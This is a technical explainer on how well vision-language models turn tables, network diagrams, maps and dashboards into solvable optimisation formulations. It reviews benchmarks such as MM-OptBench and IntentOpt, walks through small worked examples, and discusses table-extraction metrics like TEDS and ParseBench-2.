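# Recovering formal problem specifications from tables, graphs, maps and dashboards with vision-language models

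## What has to be recovered, and how a model reads an image

Recovering a formal problem specification from an image means turning a table, network diagram, map or dashboard into an exact mathematical problem that a computer program can solve. The task belongs to operations research, the branch of applied mathematics concerned with decisions such as how to route vehicles, schedule machines or share out generating capacity. Organisations seldom describe such problems entirely in text. The rules may be in an email, the capacities on a diagram and the demand on a dashboard, and a specialist has to copy the figures across before any calculation can start. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, could in principle do both the copying and the mathematics. *MM-OptBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the first tests of whether they can. Earlier benchmarks of optimisation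 modelling, such as NL4Opt, supplied everything as text.

### The four parts of a specification

A formal problem specification contains everything a program needs in order to compute the answer. It has four parts:

- The instance data are the particular numbers and relations of one problem, such as costs, capacities, connections and delivery windows.
- The decision variables stand for the choices still open, for example how much to send along each road.
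- The constraints are the equations and inequalities that every acceptable choice must satisfy.
- The objective is the quantity to make as small or as large as possible.

The variables, constraints and objective, written as mathematics, make up the formulation. Xiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Operations Research*, a survey of the field, give its general shape as

$$\min_{x} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) \le 0, \;\; h_j(x) = 0,$$

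where $x$ holds the decision variables, $f$ is the objective, and the functions $g_i$ and $h_j$ express the constraints. The instance data enter as the coefficients inside those functions.

A solver is a program that takes a formulation and its data and searches for the best solution. Exact methods guarantee the optimum but can be slow on large problems. Heuristic methods aim for a good solution in reasonable time, without that guarantee. Even an exact method guarantees the optimum only for the problem as it was entered. The solver has no access to the image, so one misread capacity yields an optimal plan for the wrong network, usually with no error message. In MM-OptBench, code written by GPT-5.4, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, ran successfully in 91.8% of samples but returned a correct result on a single attempt for only 52.1% of problems.

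### A four-node example

The example used throughout is a small problem from *GOBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that presents the same network problems as text and as diagrams. Four arrows connect four points, A, B, C and D, and each arrow has a capacity: A→B=5, A→C=4, B→D=3, C→D=6. The task is to find how much can flow from A to D at once. A drawing of this network as points joined by arrows is called a node-link diagram.

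Let $x_{AB}$ be the amount sent from A to B, and likewise for the other arrows. The full formulation is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & x_{AB} + x_{AC} \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_{AB} = x_{BD} && \text{(what enters B leaves B)} \\
& x_{AC} = x_{CD} && \text{(what enters C leaves C)} \\
& 0 \le x_{AB} \le 5, \quad 0 \le x_{AC} \le 4, \\
& 0 \le x_{BD} \le 3, \quad 0 \le x_{CD} \le 6.
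\end{aligned}
$$

The optimum is 7. All flow from A to B must continue along B→D, which carries at most 3, so $x_{AB} \le 3$. The arrow A→C carries at most 4, so the total cannot exceed 3 + 4 = 7. Sending 3 units through B and 4 through C achieves this, leaving 2 units of capacity unused on A→B and 2 on C→D. The drawing shows the same bound, since removing B→D and A→C, whose capacities add up to 7, leaves no path from A to D.

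The description "a small directed network with two routes from A to D and capacities between 3 and 6" is accurate and would make a decent caption for the diagram. But a solver can't use it, because the formulation needs each number attached to the right arrow and each arrow pointing the right way. Most tests of vision-language models don't require that. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Grid2Matrix* that a model can often do well on popular benchmarks from a few salient cues and general knowledge, without reading out the whole image.

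### From pixels to tokens

Text reaches a language model as symbols. Software splits the string "B→D=3" into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In text, 3 and 8 are distinct characters, but when they are drawn small in an image, they differ by only a few pixels. The image also links the 3 to the arrow from B to D only by placing them near each other.

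Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, write the most common design as a chain of functions. For an image $x$ and a text $\sigma$,

$$\text{VLM}(x, \sigma) = \text{LM}\big(\text{FLAT}(\text{CONN}(\psi(x)),\, \phi(\sigma))\big).$$

The vision encoder $\psi$ turns pieces of the image into vectors. The connector CONN converts those vectors to the size that the language model accepts, while $\phi$ does the ordinary lookup for the text. FLAT joins both into one sequence, and the language model LM continues that sequence with its answer, one token at a time. (Some models, Llama 3.2 among them, feed the image in by a different route called cross-attention.)

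The image may be scaled down before any of this happens. Anthropic's developer guide, *Vision*, gives a maximum longer side of 2,576 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later and 1,568 for older Claude models, with a separate cap on the number of patches. Anthropic's software picks the largest size that meets both limits and keeps the image's proportions. A dashboard captured at 3840×2160 pixels becomes 2576×1449 on a current model and 1456×819 on an older one. A digit 12 pixels tall shrinks to about 8 pixels on the current model and under 5 on the older one. Decimal points, minus signs and arrowheads are the most likely to be lost.

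Image resolution settings differ considerably between providers. OpenAI's guide says that GPT-6 Astra keeps such an image at full size by default, using 8,160 patches of 32×32 pixels, while a "low" setting shrinks it to fit within 512×512 pixels. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use about 1,120 tokens per image by default and between 280 and 2,240 on request. Token counts can't be used to compare sharpness across companies, since each token may summarise a different area. A score for "reading dashboards" also depends on the resolution setting, which many papers leave at its default.

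Next, software cuts the image into small squares called patches. Smaller patches preserve finer detail but make the sequence longer and require more computation, a trade-off that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes as the choice of a model's "pixel vocabulary". Patch boundaries are set without regard to content, so a digit or a table cell can fall across two patches. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with coloured grids. They kept the image at 512×512 pixels and the patches at 16×16, varied the number of cells, and trained a small network (a probe) to read the grid from the encoder's output. The probe recovered cells that lay wholly inside a patch more accurately than cells split by a boundary. Accuracy generally fell as the grids became denser, but it rose sharply at 32×32 cells, where each cell fills exactly one patch.

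The vision encoder then computes a vector for each patch, using information from the other patches. Here the model has to represent relations as well as shapes, for example, that the line leaving B is the same line that reaches D several patches away.

Many models merge neighbouring patches before passing them to the language model. Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an 896×896 image into 64×64 = 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 16×16 = 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token therefore covers 56×56 pixels, enough to hold several digits of a dense table. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges fewer patches per token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector, a small neural network that compresses each 2×2 block of vectors into one token, and a separate mechanism that passes features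 from several encoder layers directly into the language model. *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder* (2025) calls this kind of down-sampling an information bottleneck, accepted for the sake of speed.

It is hard to tell how much information the connector destroys. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li and colleagues checked whether images that were close neighbours before the connector were still neighbours after it. In LLaVA and Idefics2, two older open models, roughly half of the neighbours changed. They also trained a network to rebuild the original vectors from the converted ones. In both models, poor reconstruction of the patches that mattered for a question was associated with wrong answers. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90% of its neighbour relations, yet its converted vectors were better than the originals at finding similar images, and its reconstruction errors showed no clear link with its mistakes.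 Evidently, a connector can rearrange information without losing it. Poor reconstruction may also come from a reconstruction network that learned badly rather than from a lossy connector, and the method cannot separate the two.

Finally, the language model may receive a detail and fail to use it. The evidence for this is stronger. On 32×32 grids in three colours, Zhang and colleagues' probes read every cell correctly from the encoders of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Yet when the complete Qwen3-VL model had to write out a grid of only 12×12, it got 35.0% of cells right, about what guessing would give. Both models' accuracy fell from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which they write, which suggests that they lose track of their position in a long answer. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for diagrams much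 like the four-node example. Qwen3-VL 8B named the direction of an arrow correctly 53.9% of the time, where chance is 50%, although a simple linear probe could recover the direction from the model's internal states. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, on questions about the colour, material or shape of objects, 84.4% of a LLaVA model's errors and 70.0% of a Qwen model's errors came from failing to use evidence the model had encoded.

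The comparison favors the probe, because researchers train it on the task while the model answers without such training. These results therefore show that the detail survives somewhere inside the model, but they are weaker evidence of how easily the language model could use it. They also come from fairly small open models, because outsiders cannot inspect the internal states of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Still, they make it doubtful that sharper images alone will fix reading errors.

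OpenAI warns that its current models are weak at reading small text, telling solid, dashed and dotted lines apart, and locating things precisely, and that their counts may be approximate. Copying instance data falls under Anthropic's advice against using its current Claude models without human oversight for "tasks requiring perfect precision".

### How small errors add up

If a model reads each entry of a table correctly with probability $p$, and errors are independent, it reads all $n$ entries correctly with probability $p^n$. For 60 entries at 99% accuracy, this is $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$, so the model makes at least one mistake in nearly half of such tables. At 99.9% accuracy, it reads about 94% of them without a mistake.

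| Facts to read | 99% right each | 99.9% right each | 99.99% right each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 55% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |

The first row matches the four-node example in size, counting a start, an end and a capacity for each of the four arrows. Diagrams contain more facts than printed numbers.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but real errors often aren't. A model that skips a row gets every entry in it wrong, and a blurred image causes many errors at once. If 99% of entries are right on average, the share of perfect 60-entry tables could lie anywhere between 40%, when no table has more than one error, and 99%, when all the errors fall in the same few tables. On Zhang and colleagues' 12×12 grids, for example, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, read 99.2% of cells correctly. If errors had been independent, about 31% of the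 grids would have been perfect. In fact 69.7% were, and the flawed grids had almost four wrong cells each on average. The calculation is best taken as a warning that neither accuracy per entry nor the rate of exact extraction (instance data recovered with no wrong, missing or added entry) can be worked out from the other.

### Reading, formulating and reasoning

After extracting the data exactly, a model must still formulate the problem, which is a separate ability. The drawing of the four-node network doesn't show the rule that whatever enters B must leave it, so the model has to know that flow problems work this way and write the constraint down. Reasoning to an answer, as many visual mathematics tests require, is a third ability. In this example, it means working through the problem to arrive at 7. A system that hands its formulation to a solver doesn't need this third ability.

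A wrong final answer does not show which ability failed. A model that answers 9 may have left out the two balance constraints, or may have added the capacities on the arrows leaving A, and in both cases it could have read the diagram perfectly. To tell such cases apart, Chen and colleagues require and check four outputs for every problem: a mapping of the names in the input to numbered nodes, the rebuilt network, a program for the solver, and the model's own proposed solution.

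MM-OptBench instead gives the model the correct instance data as text, which Li and colleagues call oracle reading, so any remaining failure must come from the formulation or the code. For each failed problem, they also ask the model in a new query just to transcribe the data. A faulty transcript points to a reading error, while a correct one suggests the error came later but doesn't prove it, because the model may have used different numbers the first time.

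## How often models recover a whole problem

Until 2026, tests of optimisation modelling left images out. The NL4Opt competition of 2022 used word problems in linear programming, where the objective and constraints are all linear. IndustryOR added realistic business tasks with more varied constraints, and OptMATH added harder classes of problem, including some nonlinear ones. The problems in all three tend to be small. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *OPT-Engine* that the network-flow tasks in OptMATH typically have around five nodes. In their conference slides, they count 245 problems in NL4Opt, 100 in IndustryOR and 166 in OptMATH. Some of the reference answers were also wrong. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) reports a "surprisingly high error rate" in such datasets and ranks models on cleaned versions.

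### How MM-OptBench builds a problem

Li and colleagues released MM-OptBench in May 2026. It has 780 problems in six families, including network flow, routing and scheduling. The families divide into 26 subcategories, each with ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems. The text states the rules and the goal, while the figures contain most of the instance data. In a minimum-cost-flow problem, for example, the text explains that each node's label is its supply or demand and each arrow's label is its capacity and cost, but all the values are in the drawing.

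One of the smaller scheduling problems shows how the work divides. Its figure is a chart with one row of blocks per job. Each block carries a machine and a processing time, and the blocks run from left to right in the order in which the job must pass through them:

| Job | First operation | Second operation | Third operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | machine 1, time 2 | machine 2, time 6 | machine 3, time 7 |
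| J2 | machine 2, time 1 | machine 3, time 5 | machine 1, time 6 |
| J3 | machine 3, time 8 | machine 1, time 5 | machine 2, time 8 |

The text adds that a machine can handle only one operation at a time, that operations can't be interrupted, and that the goal is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The earliest possible finishing time is 21, because job J3 alone takes 8 + 5 + 8 = 21 and the other two jobs can be scheduled around it.

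To produce such a problem, a generator first picks a structure (such as the number of jobs and machines, and whether most jobs need the same machine) and then fills in the numbers. Experts, with some help from a language model, check the result for inconsistencies, and an exact solver finds the optimum. Software then produces the text, figure, reference formulation, reference program and stored answer from the same data record. This guards against a common fault in hand-made benchmarks, where someone corrects a number in the question but forgets to update the answer key. Further checks reject figures that are hard to read or that reveal part of the solution, such as a map with the best route already drawn.

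Solving all 780 problems exactly took about 0.6 hours of processor time. Li and colleagues estimate that people spent 800 to 900 hours on the project, mainly on the generators and on checking the figures.

Difficulty depends on structure more than on the size of the numbers. Harder problems have more entities, tighter links between them and more rules to combine. The problems have between 12 and 7,464 decision variables and constraints combined, with a median of 160. Minimum-cost-flow networks range from 6 nodes and 7 arrows to 20 nodes and 52 arrows. Each arrow has a start, an end, a capacity and a cost, and each node has a balance, so the smallest network contains 34 facts and the largest 228. A model that read each fact correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would recover the entire smallest network in 71% of attempts and the entire largest network in 10%.

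### What counts as solved

The model must return a formulation and a Python program. Li and colleagues score only the program, which they run for up to 30 minutes. For an optimisation problem, the program must return the known optimal value, in most cases to within one millionth. If the task is only to satisfy constraints, it must return a complete assignment that satisfies them all. Results that pass are called solver-correct. Any valid formulation passes, however unusual, and so does any one of several equally good schedules.

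This check also lets some misreadings through. Suppose a model reads the first operation of job J2 as taking 2 units of time instead of 1. The best finishing time is still 21, so the program passes with wrong data. If the model reads the last operation of job J3 as 3 instead of 8, the best finishing time drops to 20 and the program fails. A solver-correct result is therefore good evidence that the model recovered the problem, but it doesn't prove that the model read every value correctly. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the extracted data, because an error that was harmless in the original problem can change the plan when a machine is slower.

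### The scores

Li and colleagues ran six general-purpose models five times each. GPT-5.4 (March 2026 version), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran at a high reasoning setting. Qwen-VL-Max (August 2025 version) ran without a reasoning mode switched on. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, except in the first column of figures, which shows the percentage of attempts where the code ran.

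| Model | Code ran | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@1, easy | pass@1, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 52.1 | 68.3 | 67.6 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 92.5 | 51.3 | 64.4 | 64.5 | 33.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3 | 23.5 | 31.3 | 38.8 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 78.6 | 20.3 | 34.7 | 32.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 64.0 | 16.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 | 5.6 |
| GLM-4.5V | 69.0 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 29.3 | 3.5 |
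| Average of the six | 79.9 | 29.9 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 15.9 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are effectively tied, because their scores differ by less than one point and each varies by nearly that much from run to run. The other four are far behind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a mid-sized model, below Anthropic's Opus line, so its score is a poor guide to what the company's best model could do at the time.

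For the two leading models, more than two in five of the programs that ran returned a wrong result. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, about seven in ten did. These shares are one minus the ratio of pass@1 to the share of code that ran.

The scores in the pass@4 column are higher because a problem counts as solved if any one of four attempts is right. The benchmark includes the answers, so the right attempt can be identified. A planner with a new problem has no answer to check against and would need another way to choose among four programs that disagree.

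The average on MM-OptBench falls from 43.4% on easy problems to 30.2% on medium and 15.9% on hard ones. Size alone seems to lower accuracy much less when the whole problem is given as text. In *OPT-Engine*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues enlarged text problems of ten standard types, and the accuracy of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high or slipped only slightly as long as the models could write code for a solver. Difficulty reading the images is therefore a plausible cause of the fall in MM-OptBench, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because MM-OptBench's hard problems also have more complicated rules and several of its problem types don't appear in OPT-Engine.

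Three further models, MathCoder-VL-8B, MM-Eureka and MM-PRM, solved no problems in five runs. All three are small open models trained for visual mathematics, but their failures seem to reflect difficulty writing working programs more than any effect of that training. MM-PRM never returned a usable program in the required format, and MathCoder-VL-8B failed to do so in 72.7% of cases. MM-Eureka usually did produce a program, but most of its programs crashed. When Li and colleagues gave the three models the correct data as text, they solved 0, 1 and 0 of the 780 problems. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the general-purpose model from which MM-Eureka was trained, solved none of the 260 easy problems when given the data as text, so the failure was present before the mathematical training.

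All three models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the task requires long, working solver code. A fair test of mathematical training would compare a larger model with and without it, but MM-OptBench doesn't include such a pair.

### Families of problems and kinds of figure

Scores differ a great deal between families, and each family has its own style of figure. The percentages below are pass@1.

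| Family | Main kinds of figure | Six-model average | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial and logical | Tables and matrices | 42.5 | 82.3 | 49.2 |
| Location, covering and assignment | Maps with coverage circles, compatibility graphs, tables | 37.7 | 59.7 | 63.1 |
| Network optimisation | Node-link diagrams with labelled arrows | 28.4 | 39.6 | 68.5 |
| Routing | Maps of numbered locations, with tables of demand or vehicles | 24.9 | 41.5 | 46.7 |
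| Multi-period planning | Dashboards with timelines, heatmaps and tables | 23.5 | 43.8 | 33.7 |
| Scheduling | Operation charts, precedence diagrams, machine tables | 20.6 | 46.8 | 39.5 |

These scores don't establish that tables are the easiest figures to read and operation charts the hardest, because the mathematics changes along with the figure from one row to the next. A scheduling problem needs constraints that stop two operations from using the same machine at once, and these are awkward to write correctly even with perfect data. A knapsack problem, which asks which items to take within a set of limits, needs one short inequality per limit. The low scheduling score could come from the chart, the constraints or both.

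The two leading models don't rank the families in the same order either. Network diagrams are Gemini's best family and GPT-5.4's worst. The difference seems to involve reading the diagrams, because the two models scored within two points of each other on network problems when given the correct data as text. But this finding applies to GPT-5.4 and these particular diagrams, and doesn't show that node-link diagrams are hard in general.

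The scoring rule adds another complication, because some optimal values rarely change when a model misreads the problem. Graph colouring, in the top row, means finding the fewest colours needed to give every pair of connected points different colours. One of the medium problems has 15 points and 51 connections and needs five colours, and a model that overlooks one connection may well still arrive at five. On a routing map, the tour has to visit every location, so misplacing one almost always changes the total distance and makes the model's answer wrong. Tables and matrices may lead partly because misreadings are less likely to change the answers to their problems.

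Separating the effect of the figure from the effect of the problem would require drawing the same data in two ways, such as showing a graph-colouring problem as a matrix and as a node-link diagram. MM-OptBench always uses a matrix for graph colouring, but Li and colleagues publish the data record behind every figure, so someone else could fairly easily draw the second version.

### Turning network diagrams into code

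Comparing MM-OptBench with text benchmarks doesn't show how much of the low scoring is due to images, because text scores depend heavily on the choice of problems. The leading closed models reach 86–88% in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind* (2026), which covers 12 categories of optimisation problem described in words. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 struggle to exceed 27% on the hard problems in *OptiVerse*, a collection that includes optimal control and game theory. Measuring the effect of images would require testing models on the same problems in both text and image form.

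*Vision Language Models for Optimization-Driven Intent Processing in Autonomous Networks* (Ahmed, Zhu and Choudhury, 2026) provides one, on a small scale. It concerns telecommunications, where an operator might sketch a network, write the capacities on the links and ask for the cheapest way to route the traffic. Its benchmark, IntentOpt, dates from January 2026 and has 85 problems, five in each of 17 categories. Each problem has two versions. In one, a short text states the goal and an annotated diagram contains all the numbers. In the other, the numbers are in the text and there is no diagram. The model has to write Python code for Gurobi, a commercial solver.

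The networks have at most ten nodes, and most of the models tested were small. Ahmed and colleagues chose GPT-5-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were their makers' cheaper models, and the open model Llama 3.2 11B Vision. "Correct value" in the table means that the program's result was within 1% of the optimum, a looser test than MM-OptBench's. The percentages are out of the 85 problems, using the plainest of three prompts.

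| Model | Code ran, diagram | Code ran, text only | Correct value, diagram | Correct value, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 71.8 | 92.9 | 44.7 | 85.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.4 | 80.0 | 29.4 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4 | 74.1 | 41.2 | 67.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 17.6 | 16.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Ahmed and colleagues emphasise the first pair of columns, where the three closed models score 12 to 21 points lower when the numbers are moved into a diagram. The second pair is more informative, and the drop there is about twice as large: 41 points for GPT-5-Mini, 36 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the diagram, GPT-5-Mini went from being right six times out of seven to being wrong more often than right. Llama 3.2 lost almost nothing, but only because it could barely do the task from text.

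Fewer runs succeed with a diagram, even though the code is much the same in both versions. One likely reason is that IntentOpt counts a run as successful only if the solver finds a solution. A misread number can make a problem impossible to solve, for instance when total supply no longer equals total demand. These failures are visible, but the rest of the loss comes from programs that ran and gave a wrong value.

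With 85 problems, the confidence intervals are wide. The 95% interval for the share of GPT-5-Mini's code that runs is 62–81% with diagrams and 83–98% with text. In the results Ahmed and colleagues report, the diagram and text intervals overlap for Claude Haiku 4.5 and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although they state that the intervals are separate for all three closed models. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt, because all three models scored lower with diagrams on both measures under every prompt tested.

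The choice of prompt mattered less. Telling GPT-5-Mini to act as an expert in network optimisation raised its share of correct values on diagrams from 44.7% to 51.8%. Asking it to explain its reasoning in code comments gave 43.5%. That prompt also reduced the share of programs that ran, for both GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that wordy reasoning interferes with writing code.

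Accuracy varies widely by problem category, which the averages don't show. GPT-5-Mini found the correct value for 92% of the problems in five "geometric and combinatorial" categories, such as the travelling salesman problem, but for only 25% in the other twelve, which are mostly about flows and assignments. Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same split, at 88% and 22%. On maximum flow, the problem type in the four-node example, each of the three closed models got one network in five right.

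The low scores on flow problems could again come from difficulty reading the figure or difficulty formulating the problem, since a model must get the direction of every arrow right and also write the balance constraints. Ahmed and colleagues inspected 50 failures and traced 42% to misreading and most of the others to faulty constraints or code. They don't give text-only results by category, which would show where each kind of error was concentrated.

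The results for circulation problems, where flow moves around a network with no start or end, look suspicious. None of the four models found a single correct value, although all of the code from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran. The typical error was exactly 100% for every model. A returned value of zero produces that error, so the programs probably sent no flow at all. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to constraints that the models left out. But since four different models made the same mistake every time, the text and diagram may also have left the missing requirement unclear.

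Ahmed and colleagues also took one problem from a diagram to a working network. Claude Haiku 4.5 received a diagram of two nodes joined by two links, with 193 units to send. The first link could carry 99 units at a cost of 2 per unit, and the second 199 units at a cost of 7 per unit. The best plan fills the first link and sends the remaining 94 units over the second, for a total cost of 99 × 2 + 94 × 7 = 856. The model's code found this plan, and other software converted it into forwarding rules, installed them on a test network and checked them, all in 12.2 seconds. This shows that the steps can be connected, but the diagram contained so few numbers that it barely tested the model's ability to read one.

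### Newer models and less tidy figures

All of these scores come from models that their makers have since replaced. The version of MM-OptBench current in November 2026 still covers the same nine models, with no results for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5. IntentOpt's models are even older. The two benchmarks have no models in common, so comparing their scores can't show a trend over time. MM-OptBench includes two Alibaba models released four months apart, and the later one scored 3.5 points higher. However, only the later model had its reasoning mode on, which may explain some of the difference.

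In *VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to solve routing and scheduling problems directly. The model receives a text description of each instance along with a drawing of it, so the results don't measure how well a model can recover a problem from a picture.

A high score from a newer model on MM-OptBench would also need careful interpretation. The problems, reference programs and evaluation code are all public, so a model trained after May 2026 may have seen them. New problems from the same generators would be a better test.

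Both benchmarks are also easier than real documents. Software drew every figure from clean data. Li and colleagues spaced out the labels, limited crossing lines, rejected anything unreadable, and made sure the text and figures together contained everything a model needed. Ahmed and colleagues used standard layouts and acknowledge that operators' own sketches vary more. Neither benchmark includes a photographed whiteboard, a dashboard still showing last month's numbers, or an email that contradicts the diagram. For the same model used in the same way, the published scores are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate performance on everyday material.

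MM-OptBench's main scores come from single attempts in which the models couldn't run their code and repair it, but a working system doesn't have to be used that way. Li and colleagues found that one round of revision added a few points for the three weaker models they tried it on. They didn't test systems that search for missing information or ask the user a question.

None of these scores has a human baseline for comparison. Li and colleagues left one out because the task calls for someone who can read the figures, formulate the problem and program a solver, and because people who had built the benchmark would not be independent judges. It is unknown how often a specialist copying 228 facts from a diagram by hand would get one of the hard problems right on the first attempt.

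## Reading tables and matrices

Tables and matrices had the highest average score in MM-OptBench, which fits the intuition that printed numbers in a grid are the easiest thing to copy. A solver also needs each number matched to its item, period or route, and a table shows this almost entirely through position.

### From picture to labelled numbers

In a table of delivery costs from two plants, the label "Plant 1" might appear once, beside three rows for three cities. The heading "Cost, thousand euros" might span two columns, "Road" and "Rail".

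The first step is to find the rows and columns. Ruled lines help, but many tables separate columns only with white space, and a city name that wraps onto a second line can look like an extra row. Next comes the text in each cell, where a small footnote mark can pass for another digit. Then the merged cells have to be resolved: "Plant 1" applies to all three rows, and the wide heading applies to both columns under it. The last step attaches each number to its complete set of labels and its unit, for example

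$$(\text{Plant 1, Milan};\ \text{Cost in thousand euros, Rail}) = 12.$$

If the unit is lost here and the problem's other costs are in plain euros, the solver will treat rail as almost free.

A vision-language model usually writes out the whole table in one go, so these steps describe what the output must get right more than what happens inside the model. The output format also matters, because Markdown, a simple notation that separates cells with vertical bars, cannot mark a cell as spanning two columns the way HTML, the markup language of web pages, can. *Beyond String Matching* (2026) points out that software then has to repeat the heading, join the two levels of heading into one, or leave an empty cell. An empty cell would leave "Rail" without anything to show that its figures are costs.

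*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 57 ways a model can get a table wrong and classes 27 as critical because they could mislead a reader. Several can occur even when the model reads every character correctly: two column headings are swapped, an empty cell disappears and the rest of its row shifts left, or the model loses a row boundary and gives every row the values from the row below.

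### A one-row slip

A small knapsack problem shows how the last of these errors affects a plan. Each of three items has a value and a weight, and the chosen items may weigh at most 7 in total.

| Item | Value | True weight | Weight after the slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 5 |

With $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ equal to 1 for a chosen item and 0 otherwise, the correct formulation is

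$$\text{maximise } 10x_A + 7x_B + 6x_C \quad \text{subject to} \quad 5x_A + 4x_B + 3x_C \le 7.$$

The best choice is B and C, which together weigh exactly 7 and are worth 13. Item A is the most valuable, but it leaves only 2 units of capacity, too little for either of the others.

If the weights slip up by one row and the first weight ends up at the bottom, the constraint becomes $4x_A + 3x_B + 5x_C \le 7$. The solver then picks A and B for an apparent value of 17, but their true weight is 9, which is 2 over capacity. If the weights slip down instead, the solver picks A and C for an apparent value of 16, and their true weight of 8 is also over capacity.

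The model read every digit correctly and wrote the right kind of constraint, but it put the weights in the wrong order. Adding up the column doesn't reveal this mistake, because the weights total 12 in any order. *TableVision* (2026), a paper on historical tables, uses the term "silent error" for wrong cells in a column whose total is still correct.

### What TEDS measures

Most published scores for table extraction use tree-edit-distance-based similarity, or TEDS, which *Image-based table recognition* (2019) introduced. It treats an HTML table as a tree. The root has two branches, one for the header and one for the body. Each branch divides into rows, and each row into cells. For a correct table $T$ and an extracted table $T'$,

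$$\text{TEDS}(T, T') = 1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(T, T')}{\max(|T|, |T'|)},$$

where $|T|$ is the number of nodes in the tree and EditDist is the lowest total cost of the edits that turn one tree into the other. Adding or deleting a node costs 1. Changing the text of a cell costs the share of its characters that have to change, so turning 5 into 4 costs 1 and turning 1250 into 1350 costs 0.25. A variant, TEDS-S, ignores the text and compares only the structure.

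The knapsack table, without the column for the slip, has 19 nodes: a root, two branches, four rows and twelve cells. Three wrong weights add 3 to the edit distance, so TEDS is 1 − 3/19, or 84%, which is low enough to suggest a problem. The same three errors in a table of 50 items and six columns, which has 360 nodes, give a score of 99.2%.

Errors in headings can do more damage while lowering TEDS less. Suppose two columns of that larger table hold demand for 2025 and 2026, and the model swaps the two headings. Each heading has one wrong character out of four, so the total edit distance is 0.5 and TEDS is 99.9%, although 100 numbers are now assigned to the wrong year. If the model instead swaps the two whole columns, including their headings, every number keeps its correct label and the problem is unchanged. Yet TEDS can fall as low as 72%, because nearly every cell in both columns now differs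 from the reference. A specification can therefore be unusable despite a high TEDS, or usable despite a low one.

Newer measures are designed to score the relations directly. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) treats each row as a record whose values are keyed by their column headings, which would give the table with swapped headings about 67%. It averages this score with GriTS, which compares tables as grids. The average still penalizes wrong numbers only lightly. Doulcet and colleagues found that it gave 98.7 out of 100 to a 459-cell table with ten wrong numbers. Their ParseBench-2 checks each value together with all its row and column labels, and a single wrong digit lowers an otherwise perfect table's score by at least ten points.

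### How well current models extract tables

ParseBench-2, which appeared in November 2026, has the most recent results. Its table test covers 1,753 pages. Half of the score comes from a broad set of documents and half from four harder sets: complex headers, dense tables, financial tables and insurance rate tables. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 94.1 and Gemini 4 argon, at a low setting, scored 92.8. Only LlamaParse, a commercial document-reading product, scored higher, at 94.6. LlamaIndex makes LlamaParse and also built the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking, but the company has less reason to inflate the scores of the two general-purpose models.

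These scores are high for a strict scale, but they don't show how many tables were exactly right. A page with one wrong digit or one value under the wrong heading can score at most 90. An average of 94.1 is therefore consistent with such an error on up to 59% of pages, with the sets weighted as in the benchmark. The true share could be far lower if the errors cluster on a few pages.

*PulseBench-Tab* (Pandey, Manchkanti et al., 2026) reports how many tables each system extracted perfectly. The benchmark has 1,820 tables in nine languages, taken from financial filings, government reports and similar documents. The average table has 54 cells, and 48% of the tables contain merged cells. Gemini 3.1, since replaced by Gemini 4, had a median score of 0.939 out of 1 but extracted only 28.6% of the tables perfectly. Its typical table was nearly right, which isn't enough for a solver. The best system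 extracted 57.9% perfectly. It is a specialised product from Pulse AI, the company that made the benchmark.

Pandey and colleagues list fabricated rows, invented cell contents, wrongly merged cells and shifted data among the common errors. Their definition of a perfect table is stricter than a solver requires, because they compare text without standardising numbers. A table with 1250 in place of 1,250 doesn't count as perfect, even though the value is the same. The share of tables with usable data was therefore probably higher than 28.6%.

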